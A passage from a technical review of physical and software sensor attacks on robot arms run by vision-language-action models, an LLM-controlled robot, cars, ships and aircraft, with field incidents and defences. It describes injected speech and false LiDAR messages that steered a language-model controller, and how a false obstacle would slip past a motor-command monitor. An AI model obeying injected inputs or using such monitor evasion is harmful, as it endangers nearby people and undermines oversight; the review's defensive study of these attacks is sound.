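Lu and colleagues see strong agreement between the simulation and real-arm results, which is fair for the microphone attacks. The models that resisted a spoofed instruction in simulation also resisted it on the real arm, and OpenVLA-OFT, the most obedient model, failed in both. This part of the test was easy to simulate accurately because the model receives a short piece of text in either setting.

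Camera attacks reduced success both in simulation and on the real arm, but for three of the four models the effect was much milder in simulation. Across all four models, the real arm succeeded in 12 of 240 attempts under camera attack, compared with 33 of 40 without one. In simulation, pi0-fast's success rate never fell below 36 per cent in any set of tasks at the strongest attack level, but it failed all 60 of its attempts under attack on the real arm. A projected image only slightly reduced the success of OpenVLA-OFT, pi0 and pi0-fast in simulation, but on the real arm the three models together succeeded in two of 30 attempts.

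Ten trials is a small number, but chance does not explain a gap this large. Under the strongest simulated truncation, pi0-fast completed 48 per cent of the long tasks, its worst set. If its true success rate on the real arm had also been 48 per cent, the probability of ten failures in a row would be 0.52¹⁰, or roughly 1 in 700. The true rate on the real arm is still uncertain and could be as high as about 26 per cent.

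The training of the real policies is a more likely cause. Lu and colleagues adapted each model to the real arm with one hour of recorded demonstrations of a single task. A policy trained on so little data can score ten out of ten when the scene looks as it did in the demonstrations, then fail when the image changes a lot. We don't know how these policies would have performed with an ordinary lamp shining at the camera. Testing this would have helped show whether they failed because their training was fragile or because the attacks were especially disruptive. The simulated distortions may also have been weaker than the physical ones, or may not have fully reproduced how a real camera reacts.

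The physical tests show that real signals can make a robot arm controlled by a VLA fail at its task. They do not confirm the simulation's success rates or show that a well-trained commercial robot would fail as often as these policies did. They also count against relying on a second camera, because pi0-fast failed under every camera attack even though the real arm had one camera on its wrist and another facing the table.

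Like the driving score, the success rate does not distinguish between kinds of failure. Lu and colleagues saw grippers open early and drop the block, and saw arms hit objects or their surroundings, pick up the wrong object or move erratically. They do not report how often each happened. When a robot works near people, a collision is far more serious than picking up the wrong object, and stopping would be safer than either.

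Physical tests like this remain rare. Liu and colleagues counted 58 records of attacks on robots and similar agents that use large models, up to August 2026. Half of the records concerned perception, but Liu and colleagues judge the real-world evidence weaker than the digital evidence. They cite *Phantom Menace* for physical sensor attacks on VLAs, and no later physical test seems to have appeared by the start of December 2026. The four models covered in *Phantom Menace* are no longer the newest, and nobody has shown whether their successors resist these attacks better.

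### False LiDAR readings written in software

Some robots use a general language model to make decisions. Other software describes the surroundings in words, the model picks an action from a short list, and a controller carries it out. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) studied such a robot in the Gazebo simulator and reported a 100 per cent success rate for attacks through its LiDAR.

The robot's programs exchange messages through ROS 2, a common software framework for robots, and the attacker was another program that published false LiDAR messages on the same network. This was network intrusion, not signal injection, and no laser was involved. The test also had no live simulated LiDAR to contradict the false messages. Dorzhiev acknowledges this and adds that an attacker with the same access could have sent commands straight to the motors.

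The experiment still shows what happens once a false reading has got through. Software divided each false scan into eight directions, labelled each one clear or close, and put the description into the language model's standing instructions. With a false obstacle ahead, the model chose to turn left in all 30 runs. With obstacles reported on every side, it stopped in all 30. In the last variant, the description reported the way ahead as clear and the other seven directions as blocked, and the model again stopped in all 30 runs despite the reported way out.

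The first two of these responses would be appropriate if the robot really faced those obstacles. Dorzhiev calls the 100 per cent rate expected, because the controller did not check the description against another sensor or an earlier scan. The 90 runs are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. They all used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with the randomness in its answers set to zero, so each set of 30 came close to asking the same question 30 times. The runs show that this controller would act on false readings, but they give little evidence about a model that also received camera images and had instructions to look for contradictions.

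Dorzhiev also tested speech. Speech-recognition software transcribed synthetic voice recordings once, and the model received the transcripts as text. The injected command redirected the robot in 89 of 90 runs, and the other run timed out. In one variant, the transcription garbled most of the words, but enough of the meaning remained for the model to obey. An attacker who reaches a real microphone might therefore not need a clean signal, though the test used no microphone and so could not confirm this.

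Dorzhiev also explains why an attacker might prefer a false obstacle to a direct command. A monitor that checks for unusual motor commands would find none, because the robot's commands would be appropriate for the surroundings its sensors report. The log would show an obstacle followed by a sensible response.

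## Products in use and the record from the field

The maker of a finished product decides where to put a sensor, how to filter its output and what the software does with a doubtful reading. Researchers who test the product usually can't see those decisions, so they learn only whether the product does something wrong.

Several early tests on products succeeded. DolphinAttack's ultrasonic commands worked on Siri, Alexa, Google Now, Cortana, Samsung's and Huawei's voice assistants, and the voice-controlled navigation system in an Audi. Other researchers made a Tesla's sensors report false distances to obstacles and fail to detect real ones. In 2013, students from the University of Texas at Austin aboard the yacht White Rose of Drachs used counterfeit GPS signals to change its course. These demonstrations show that finished products can fail, but they are weak evidence of how often products in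 general would fail.

### The 2017 accelerometer alert

In March 2017 the US government warned manufacturers that sound at certain frequencies could make common chip-sized accelerometers report false motion. The updated warning, CISA's *MEMS Accelerometer Hardware Design Flaws (Update A)* (2017), credits the discovery to Timothy Trippel, Kevin Fu and three colleagues. The team had tested 20 sensor models from five makers. They could use sound to distort the readings of 75 per cent of the models and to control the readings of 65 per cent. They made a Fitbit count steps that nobody had taken, and steered a toy car by playing a music file on the phone whose accelerometer controlled the car.

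Four of the five makers (Bosch, STMicroelectronics, InvenSense and Analog Devices) confirmed the flaw. The alert records no confirmation from the fifth, Murata. The alert lists 20 models that "may be affected", the same number the team tested, so a model's presence on the list does not prove that it failed.

The makers' responses left much of the work to the companies that build these sensors into products. InvenSense said its newer sensors were less sensitive to vibration, and advised designers of critical devices to choose them and to deal with deliberate interference in their own designs. Analog Devices pointed to its filters and its guidance on mounting, and wrote that reliable operation "should be expected" when designers manage these factors properly. This division of labour is reasonable because mounting affects a sensor's exposure to vibration, but it works only if the buyer knows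 about the problem. According to Dark Reading's *Sound Waves Used to Hack Common Data Sensors*, Trippel wanted the makers to alert their customers, who tend to trust sensor data automatically.

In an alert responding to research, CISA describes a worst case in which an attacker gains some control over a device that acts mainly on unchecked sensor data. It says an attacker would probably need to be close to the device, and that the danger depends on what the device does with the readings. The alert reports no attack on a product in use.

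### Altered road signs and commercial cars

The best measurement of how well academic attacks work on products comes from printed patterns on road signs, although these are not signal injection. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reproduced three published methods of hiding a sign and tested them on four model year 2023 or 2024 cars from best-selling US brands.

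An attacker does not usually know which network a commercial car uses. The researchers therefore designed each pattern to fool one of two public detectors and tested whether it would fool the car too. One car recognised stop signs, two recognised speed-limit signs and one recognised both, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector. For each combination, they drove towards the sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park in sunny weather. They counted an attack as successful if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

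Two of the 30 combinations worked, or 6.7 per cent. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6 per cent against detectors that the attacker had not seen. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, and both worked in all three runs. The published rates also poorly predicted which attack would work. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9 per cent, produced one of the two successes.

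Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the cars' memory of signs, which tracking software in research studies usually lacks. They placed a sign in view of each car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work every time the car might detect it, whereas a fake sign has to work only once. If the car has five independent chances to detect a sign, and each kind of attack works half the time, hiding succeeds on 0.5⁵ of approaches, or 3 per cent, and a fake sign succeeds on 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97 per cent.

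Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed had it. Differences between the cars' networks and the public detectors may matter as much.

The 6.7 per cent figure does not apply to lasers or sound, because a printed pattern has to exploit a weakness that two networks share, while a light that blinds a camera only has to reach the sensor. The memory is relevant to both kinds of attack because it stores detections regardless of what caused them.

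*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), an earlier test with a more alarming result, reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving. That is compatible with the later study by Wang and colleagues, in which one car failed reliably while the others did not. The later study covered only four models, which is a small sample, and it tested what the cars displayed, not how they drove.

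The researchers reported the flaw to the maker of the vulnerable car. Under an agreement with the companies, they published a list of five models without saying which four they had tested, so an owner cannot tell from the paper which car is vulnerable.

### Satellite navigation in daily service

Satellite navigation has by far the largest field record of any sensor discussed here. Its signals are weak when they arrive, so one transmitter can affect receivers over a wide area. A US warning about military jamming in May 2026 covered a radius of 210 nautical miles (about 390 kilometres) near the ground and 366 nautical miles at high altitude.

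The best long-term figures come from data that aircraft record automatically. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), published by IATA, the airlines' trade association, uses such data from a programme with more than 300 operators. GPS losses rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 39.9 in 2023 and 56.1 in 2024. The provisional figure for 2025 is 57.1, which could rise as late data arrive. The programme recorded about 1.5 million losses in 30.7 million flights between August 2021 and December 2025.

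These figures are the most reliable count of interference, but they mainly cover jamming because they count lost signals. Spoofing is more deceptive and can happen without interrupting the signal. In February 2026, IATA was still developing a way to measure it.

Counts of spoofing depend more on people noticing it than the automatically recorded loss rate does. Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* cites IATA's separate collection of incident reports, in which reported jamming rose by 67 per cent and reported spoofing by 193 per cent between 2023 and 2025. The loss rate rose by 43 per cent over the same period. Some of the faster growth in reports may reflect greater awareness or more traffic.

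Jamming reports became so numerous that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) now lets airlines leave out cases with no effect on safety, but it still asks them to report every spoofing event. RNTF's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), a summary by a group that campaigns for backups to GPS, attributes to EASA a count of about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach to landing. The summary also repeats an estimate that the true number is 50 times higher, or about 300,000. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, cites an industry count of more than 430,000 jamming and spoofing incidents in 2024. These totals measure different things, so combining them would not give a better estimate.

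EASA also monitors interference without waiting for reports. Aircraft broadcast their position along with a rating of its quality, and many poor ratings in one area suggest jamming. A jump in position that would require an impossible speed suggests spoofing. In the 30 days to 25 November 2026, EASA listed 49 affected airspace regions, from Poland to Myanmar, and marked ten of them for spoofing.

In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to ships, which also broadcast their GPS positions. When spoofing displaces many ships, their tracks show impossible movements at the same time. They found 31 persistent trouble spots in data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. The locations and timing were consistent with regional conflicts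 and economic sanctions.

Both methods detect impossible movement. They are good at finding crude spoofing over a wide area, but would probably miss a single ship whose reported position drifted by a few hundred metres. A crew would also be least likely to notice this kind of spoofing.

### Accidents with a suspected link

The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah in May 2025. gCaptain, a shipping news site, notes that a British maritime security centre had reported several hours of GPS interference in the Red Sea the day before. Tracking analysts concluded that counterfeit signals had probably misled the ship. According to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*, the operator had not publicly confirmed this.

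RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) connects the grounding to the work of Raymaker and colleagues, who had found spoofing in the Red Sea. Their data, which end about three months before the ship ran aground, make spoofing a more plausible cause but can't show what the ship's receiver reported that day.

A month later the tanker Front Eagle turned sharply to the right in the Gulf of Oman and collided with another tanker, the Adalynn. Both caught fire. RNTF's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* presents this as a case of satellite interference. Interference was common in the area, but the turn alone does not show whether the crew or the autopilot was responding to a false position.

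The best-documented accident involved GPS jamming. Just after midnight on 14 May 2026, an air ambulance crashed in the Capitan Mountains of New Mexico, killing two pilots and two flight nurses. According to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) from the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, the military was jamming GPS across the region and had announced it in advance. The crew told the controller they had lost GPS and asked for a heading. They first requested a landing approach that relied on GPS, then changed to one that uses radio beams from the ground. Three other aircraft reported losing GPS.

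At about 00:05 air traffic control asked the military to stop jamming, and the aircraft's broadcasts soon returned to normal. The crew then reported that they could see Ruidoso, their destination, and the controller cleared them to approach by sight. At about 00:10 a supervisor told the military that jamming could resume, and gaps reappeared in the broadcasts. The sky was clear but moonless, and at about 00:15 the aircraft hit one of the mountains between it and the airport.

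The preliminary report does not determine a cause. Funk (2026), in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*, reports that the jamming made the GPS malfunction, but does not claim that it caused the crash. The Department of the Interior's bulletin to government pilots, *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), treats jamming as a possible contributor to the crew's loss of navigation. It is unclear how much that loss mattered once the crew had chosen to fly by sight. A separate tracking device on board recorded GPS positions until the end, so at least one receiver on the aircraft still worked.

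*NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026), from the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, explains some of the jamming near the military test range. Some tests there use counterfeit GPS signals, and the Army placed jammers around the edge of the range to stop those signals from misleading civilian aircraft, on the premise that a missing position is safer than a false one.

### How crews and automation coped

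Most encounters end without an accident. *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* (Noëth, 2026) describes one large disruption on 9 November 2026. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) reports that interference disrupted a Finnair flight's approach to Kuopio, Finland, that same month, but the crew climbed away, approached from another direction and still landed on time. During a 2022 spoofing event near Dallas, pilots used ground-based navigation and guidance from radar controllers. The event delayed more than 230 departures, according to *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, a report by the US government's audit office, GAO.

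Crews recovered in these cases because they had sources of position that did not depend on satellites. Much of an airliner's equipment relies on satellite signals, and IATA lists effects of interference on the navigation display, terrain warnings, collision avoidance, the position broadcast to other aircraft and the data link to controllers. One false position or time can disrupt several of these systems at once. Receivers can also keep malfunctioning after the interference ends. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, a significant number of receivers took more than 30 minutes to recover.

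Terrain warnings are a real example of a false reading leading to a wrong manoeuvre. The warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground, so if a false position puts the aircraft beside a mountain, the system issues a "pull up" warning. EASA's examples of events that airlines should report include steep climbs made in response to false terrain warnings, without first coordinating with air traffic control. The aircraft may climb towards other traffic even when the software works as designed and the pilots follow their training.

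Franklin (2026), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, an article for EASA's safety community, emphasises that the aircraft remains fully controllable. The main burden falls on the crew, who may not know at first whether their own equipment has failed or the whole area is affected. Comparing sources and talking to controllers takes attention that they may need for weather or a landing.

Advice at sea is similar. After interference in the Red Sea in May 2025, MSCIO (2025), a European naval information centre for merchant ships, suggested that ships use traditional non-electronic navigation in affected areas. Harding (2026) reports in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* that shipping companies were retraining crews in those techniques by November 2026.

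In these accounts, the false positions reached conventional receivers, displays and warning systems, and people decided what to do. None describes a learned model choosing the course. The record is therefore good evidence of how one false input spreads through deployed automation, but only indirect evidence of how a learned planner would respond, since it might ignore a false position or follow it.

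### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, after automation on each plane kept acting on a false sensor reading. The crashes killed 346 people in total. Nobody attacked the sensors, and the software was not a learned model.

The 737 MAX had two sensors for its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A flight-control function called MCAS lowered the nose when this angle appeared dangerously high, using only one of the two sensors at a time. On the Lion Air flight, one sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots raised it, and after a short pause MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times. Indonesia's accident investigators traced the error to a faulty calibration during an earlier repair.

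The second sensor gave correct readings throughout, but MCAS did not use them. Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors and limits MCAS to one activation per high-angle event. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, but that crew switched off the electric trim motor that MCAS used to move the tail, and landed safely. Human intervention could therefore work, but only if the crew found the right response quickly amid several other warnings.

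Investigators disagreed about why the sensor failed on the Ethiopian flight. Ethiopia's investigators blamed an electrical fault in their final report, while the US and French agencies thought a bird strike more likely. The investigators had flight recorders and years to study the evidence. An operator checking a robot's ordinary logs after a strange stop would have much less to work with.

### How often attacks happen

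The official counts cover only aircraft and ships, so they don't show whether anyone has maliciously injected a signal into a robotaxi, a delivery robot or an AI-guided drone. Outsiders can't compile the same kind of record for robotaxis, which don't broadcast the quality of their LiDAR readings the way aircraft broadcast the quality of their position data, so even a complete absence of public cases would be hard to interpret.

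Lack of motive would be a strong explanation. IATA identifies armed forces as the most significant source of deliberate, debilitating interference with civil aviation, and an airliner can lose its signal even when no one is targeting it. A laser, however, has to be pointed at a particular car, and someone who only wants to stop that car could put an object in front of it.

Technical difficulty would be a weaker explanation for the lack of such attacks on robotaxis. Hiding a pedestrian from a modern LiDAR takes expensive equipment and a suitable road, but blinding a camera can be cheap. If many people wanted to disrupt robotaxis this way, some of them should have made crude attempts by now.

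Those attempts might leave little trace, since in an ordinary log they would look the same as false detections that happen without an attacker. To identify an attack, an engineer would need the raw sensor data and a reason to examine it. A company that found an attack might also keep it private. The makers in the road-sign study agreed to disclosure only if their cars remained anonymous.

A lack of public cases would prove little about how many attacks have occurred, as a rough calculation shows. If a share p of attacks becomes public, and each case is independent, the chance that N attacks produce no public case is (1 − p)^N. The estimate that real spoofing events in aviation outnumber reports by 50 to one implies a p of 2 per cent. At that rate, 50 attacks would produce no public case 36 per cent of the time, and 150 attacks would produce none 5 per cent of the time. For robotaxis p could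 be far lower, since airline crews are trained to recognise interference and have a regulator that asks for reports. At 0.2 per cent, even 500 attacks would produce no public case 37 per cent of the time.

Even aviation authorities can miss interference. GAO found in November 2026 that the US Federal Aviation Administration lacked continuous monitoring and could investigate interference only after someone reported it. Finding the source is even harder. Katola reports that one analyst suspected a ship with its tracker switched off of causing the November 2026 interference over Stockholm, while a Danish naval officer pointed mostly to Russia. Interference also occurs far from war zones. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026), an opinion article, describes seven affected ships near the port of Long Beach in January 2026.

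Past frequency is also a weaker guide to future attacks than to mechanical failures, because parts tend to wear out at fairly steady rates while interference depends on people's decisions. In September 2025, MSCIO (2025) warned ships' masters "not to trust in the recent low statistics" on interference. Fourteen months later, Harding reported jamming of up to 1,000 ships a day around the Strait of Hormuz. That number probably includes ships waiting in nearby waters, because the naval advisory JMIC (2026) reported only about 30 transits of the strait a day in late September.

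## Defences: what can be proved and what tests have shown

Engineers can't predict from the field record how many attacks to expect, but they can work out how many false sensors a system could tolerate. Control theorists have proved that, in systems with redundant sensors, software can be sure of recovering the truth if and only if fewer than half of the sensors are false. The proof depends on conditions that a self-driving car only partly meets, so designers also need defences backed by tests instead of proof. Few of those tests have included an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and adjusts to it.

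### The limit on corrupted sensors

Suppose three thermometers in a greenhouse read 20, 20 and 35 degrees. If at most one reading is false, the temperature must be 20, because a true temperature of 35 would make two readings false. But if an attacker controls two thermometers and makes both read 35 when the temperature is 20, a majority vote gives the wrong answer.

With either three or four thermometers, software can correct one false reading, because the true readings outvote it. If two of three are false and agree, they outvote the true one and the software gives a wrong answer. If two of four are false, the readings can be 20, 20, 35 and 35, so the software can detect the tie but can't tell which pair is right. Correcting two false readings takes five thermometers.

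Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved the limit for systems that change over time. They describe such a system with two equations:

x(t+1) = A·x(t)

y(t) = C·x(t) + e(t)

Here x is the state, for example a position and a speed, and A describes how it changes in one step. C describes what each sensor measures, y is the set of readings, and e is what the attacker adds to them, which can be any number for an attacked sensor and is zero for the rest. Software can correct the errors from q attacked sensors exactly when any two different starting states would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors during the observation period.

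Suppose two states produce different readings on only 2q sensors. If the first state is the true one, an attacker can change q of those sensors to match the second. If the second is true, an attacker can change the other q to match the first. The software receives the same data in both cases, so no algorithm can tell them apart. With p sensors, the number of correctable false ones is therefore below p/2. Fawzi and colleagues show that almost all systems of this form reach the maximum, which is p/2 − 1 rounded up. The maximum is one false sensor out of three or four, and two out of five.

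"Almost all" is meant in the mathematical sense, and ordinary machines can be among the exceptions. One example is a cart on a straight track with two position sensors and a speedometer. Two such carts that start a metre apart and move at the same speed give identical speedometer readings, so only the two position sensors can distinguish them. Correcting q false sensors requires more than 2q sensors that can make this distinction, so the cart can't correct even one, although it has three sensors. If the position sensors disagree, the speedometer reading doesn't show which is right. Calculating the limit for a particular system can also be slow, because the worst case requires checking 2^p combinations of p sensors, which is more than a billion for 30 sensors.

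To recover the state, software can look for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the data. This search is also too slow in general, so Fawzi and colleagues instead minimise the total size of the disagreements between the readings and the estimated state. For thermometers, this gives the median. Readings of 20, 20.4 and 35 have an average of 25.1 and a median of 20.4. An attacker who controls one of three thermometers can move the average as far as they like, but the median stays between the two honest readings. In more complicated systems, the faster method may correct fewer false sensors than the slow one.

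With less redundancy, the software may still narrow down the possibilities. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) distinguishes three cases when up to s sensors are false. If any 2s sensors can be removed and the rest still determine the state, only the true state fits the data. If this holds only for removing any s sensors, a finite list of possible states remains. Otherwise the list can be infinite. Four thermometers, two of them false, are an example of the middle case. If two read 20 and two read 35, the list is 20 and 35. Detecting an attack takes less redundancy than correcting it, because even one accurate thermometer will disagree with the false ones.

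### What the proof assumes

Fawzi and colleagues assume that sensors have no noise. *A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) describes later work by Pajic and colleagues that allows for noise of limited size and small timing errors. Their method also works if fewer than half of the measurements are false, but its answer is approximate. If thermometers that are not under attack are accurate to half a degree, the median of three readings is too, even if one is false.

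The proof also assumes that the set of attacked sensors stays the same. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) justifies this by arguing that taking over a sensor is slow compared with the estimation, so an attacker who has one will probably keep it. This describes a network intruder well, but a beam of light may reach a sensor only for a moment or pass from one sensor to another. Every sensor the beam touches during the observation period then counts as false in the proof. One sound may also disturb three identical gyroscopes at once. The limit applies to the number of false sensors, which can be much larger than the number of attackers.

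The assumption of known dynamics is the hardest to satisfy on a road. Engineers know the equations for a car's position and speed, but not for a pedestrian's movements, and no simple matrix C maps a pedestrian to an array of pixels. The theory therefore suits a vehicle's estimate of its own motion much better than it suits the vehicle's list of objects on the road. Fawzi and colleagues also show that stabilising such a system despite false sensor readings is essentially the same problem as recovering its state, so a cleverer controller does not avoid the limit.

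### Shielding and filtering

The earliest place to stop a false signal is in front of the sensor or in its circuits. A metal enclosure weakens radio interference, foam weakens sound, and a filter removes frequencies outside the range the sensor should measure. Zhang, Luo and colleagues, who introduced the error-propagation graph in their review of 121 papers, list acoustic isolation for inertial sensors and hardened receivers for satellite navigation among such measures.

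Their summary gives no test figures for shielding, but a simple calculation gives an estimate of its effect. In open air, the pressure of sound from a small source falls in proportion to distance, so foam that reduces the pressure tenfold also reduces a given loudspeaker's range tenfold. This would cut the record range for attacks on inertial sensors from 7.7 metres to 77 centimetres. An attacker could compensate by using a hundred times the power or by moving closer. The shorter range is therefore a large gain for a robot behind a factory fence, but a smaller one for a drone that lands in a public street, where an attacker can get close to it.

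These measures can't protect a sensor from the kind of signal it has to receive. Zhang, Luo and colleagues also note that each one protects only one type of sensor and that stronger or better-adapted signals can overcome it.

### Sensors that test their own echoes

Active sensors can make their signals harder to imitate by varying them unpredictably. Newer LiDARs do this with random pulse timing and fingerprints, and some radar designs randomise how the frequency changes. An adaptive attack that used partial knowledge of the scan still defeated two fingerprinted LiDARs.

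In challenge-response sensing, the sensor makes an unpredictable change to its own signal and checks whether the returning signal changes to match. In the simplest version, a radar occasionally sends nothing. It should then receive no echo, so any apparent echo must come from elsewhere. If the radar is silent in a random 10 per cent of its measurements, an attacker who transmits all the time encounters no silences in n measurements with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 12 per cent after 20 measurements and about 0.5 per cent after 50. The silences leave the radar with a tenth fewer useful measurements.

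An attacker who transmits only after receiving a pulse can avoid being caught this way, but the delay in replying makes the false object appear farther away than the attacker's device. To make it appear nearer, the attacker has to predict when the pulse will come, which random timing prevents. Each of the two defences therefore works against some attacks that the other misses. However, an attacker who stops transmitting quickly enough may leave too little false signal in the silence for the sensor to register.

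The random pulse pairs in the 2026 LiDAR design by Nonaka and colleagues are also a form of challenge. In a partly emulated test, they let most measurements succeed under flooding. Pausing the LiDAR's pulses would reveal the flooding but would not recover any measurements.

Cameras and microphones emit no signal that they could switch off, so they cannot use this defence. A passive sensor can still vary when it samples its input. Regular sampling can make a fast vibration look convincingly like a slow one, whereas sampling that is irregular enough spreads it into noise. The attacker can still spoil the reading but has less control over its value.

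### Fusion under attack

Ordinary sensor fusion handles accidental errors well, but it lacks the guarantee that secure estimation provides. A weighted average gives the most weight to the sensor that appears most precise, and a false signal can appear very precise. The median in the thermometer example does not depend on how precise each reading appears.

Redundant sensors also need to have different weaknesses, because two copies of the same sensor would give much less protection. Zhang, Luo and colleagues give the example of drone flight controllers such as Pixhawk, which carry several inertial sensors with different resonant frequencies. A tone that disturbs one should leave another usable.

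Learned fusion has a weaker record in the few physical tests. In the robot-arm experiments by Lu and colleagues, models designed to use several camera views still failed in most attempts under camera attack. They had no rule for rejecting a bad image and could only combine views as they had learned to in training.

Adaptive attackers have found two general ways to get around sensor fusion in driving software. Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite one attack that falsified only the LiDAR data, in cases where the LiDAR dominated the combined result, and another that used a physical object to mislead the camera and LiDAR together. Fusion is a stronger defence when no single sensor can dominate the result and no single signal can reach several sensors.

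### Checks across time, sensors and physics

A consistency check tests whether a reading fits with other information. A solid object should block laser beams and leave a shadow behind it, so a detected object without a shadow is suspicious. A car should not jump sideways between frames, and two cameras should both show a cyclist who is in the area where their views overlap. Nearby vehicles can also compare observations if they can communicate and there is reason to trust the data they exchange.

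Guo, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots*, built a system that checks sensor readings against a robot's expected movement. The system predicts the robot's current position from its last estimated position and the command sent to its wheels. It then compares several hypotheses about which sensors are free from attack, calculates how well each one explains the new readings, and accepts the most likely. If the difference between the readings and the expected state persists over a short window, the system raises an alarm and identifies the affected sensor or motor.

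The detection method was tested on a Khepera, a small wheeled robot with three sensors, against attacks that included interference, spoofing, malicious software and physical damage. In 20 experiments, the average rates of false alarms and missed attacks were both below 1 per cent, as long as at least one of the three sensors was uncompromised. The average detection delay was at most 0.4 seconds for each attack. That is short for a small robot, but a car at 60 km/h would travel almost seven metres in that time.

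Success with two false sensors out of three is consistent with the limit of half, because the prediction adds information that the limit leaves out. Fawzi and colleagues assume nothing about where the system started, whereas the robot can predict its position from a recent estimate and the commands it sent to its wheels. The prediction gets less accurate as small errors accumulate, and it depends on earlier readings having been sound. An attacker who keeps each false change within the normal noise could gradually draw the prediction away from the truth. A stricter threshold slows such an attack but produces more false alarms in ordinary use.

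Sahu and colleagues trained a detector for the kind of camera distortions that had ruined the driving of two end-to-end models. It receives two successive frames from each of three cameras. One part compares the three views, another compares the frames over time, and a final part labels the newer frames as normal, blurred, marked with coloured strips or altered with ghost objects. The detector does not need access to the driving model and takes 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a graphics card.

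The detector correctly classified all 4,450 test samples, of which 1,780 were clean. The samples came from a simulated route that was not in the training data, but the attacks were of the same three types as in training. Two comparison methods, which look for unusual images in general, identified all the blurred samples but none of the ghost objects, and classified only about 40 per cent of all samples correctly. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that a small network can recognise the types of distortion it was trained on, but weak evidence that it would recognise a new one. The published examples also show all three cameras distorted at once, so the detector may have learned to recognise each distortion more than to detect inconsistencies between the views.

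Sahu and colleagues assumed that attackers were unaware of the detector. They argue that evading it would require very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns, and that background noise would make these hard to produce. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They also did not connect the detector to the car's controls, so the experiment does not show whether an alarm would have prevented any of the collisions.

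### Comparing a robot's camera with its joints

A robot arm often appears in its own camera's picture, which makes it an unusually good reference for checking the camera. Software can calculate where the arm should appear from the joint angles its sensors report, the known shape of each part, and the camera's position. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, compare that location with the one implied by the model's visual features. Proprioception, the sense of one's own body position, here means the joint readings.

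A VLA divides each image into small patches and represents each one with a list of numbers. The check learns from clean images what these numbers look like for patches that show the robot and for patches that show the background. During operation it gives each patch k a share πₖ of the evidence for the robot's location, with the shares adding up to 1. If dₖ is the distance from that patch to the nearest place where the arm should appear, the mismatch is

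D = √(Σ πₖ·dₖ²)

When all the evidence falls on the expected arm, D is zero. If a tenth of it falls ten patches away, D is √(0.1 × 100), or about 3.2. When D exceeds a threshold, the software finds the parts of the image that contribute most to the mismatch and makes the model ignore them, one group at a time, until D falls or the software reaches a preset limit.

Wang, Xu and Li tested the method on adversarial patterns placed in the scene, not on signal injection. Many of these patterns work across different tasks because they make the model mislocate the robot's arm, in some cases by creating features that resemble a second robot. In simulation, eight attacks reduced OpenVLA's success rate to 10 per cent or less. The defence raised it to between 40 and 75 per cent, depending on the attack and the task, and hardly changed performance on clean images. A physical robot arm completed 19 of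 20 attempts without an attack and 5 of 20 with one. With the defence, which detected the attack in all 20 attempts, it completed 16.

Wang, Xu and Li, unlike Sahu and colleagues, tested attackers who knew how the check worked. Patterns designed to keep the mismatch small could evade detection but did little more harm than random noise, while patterns that kept their full effect were caught. The result is encouraging, though the test covered variants of one attack on one model and one set of simulated tasks.

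The method's main weakness is that it checks only the robot's view of its own arm, so an attack that makes the robot misidentify a cup but leaves that view intact would pass. Blinding or blurring a whole camera would probably disturb the view of the arm and raise an alarm, but the robot could not restore the picture by ignoring a few patches. The check also assumes the joint readings are true. They come from transducers inside the arm, which may be harder to reach than a lens but can't authenticate their inputs any better than the camera can. An attacker who falsified the camera image and the joint readings to match each other could pass the check.

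### Training on distorted images

A different approach is to train the model to work despite bad inputs. Lu and colleagues retrained their four robot policies on data, 30 per cent of which contained simulated camera attacks. They chose each attack at random from the six types in their study and varied its strength, then tested the retrained policies against medium-strength versions of the same six types.

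The defence reportedly reduced performance on clean tasks by about 3 per cent, but the detailed results show an average loss of about 1.4 percentage points across all models and sets of tasks. OpenVLA lost roughly three points in each of the four sets, pi0 lost nearly eight on long tasks, and pi0-fast lost nothing on average.

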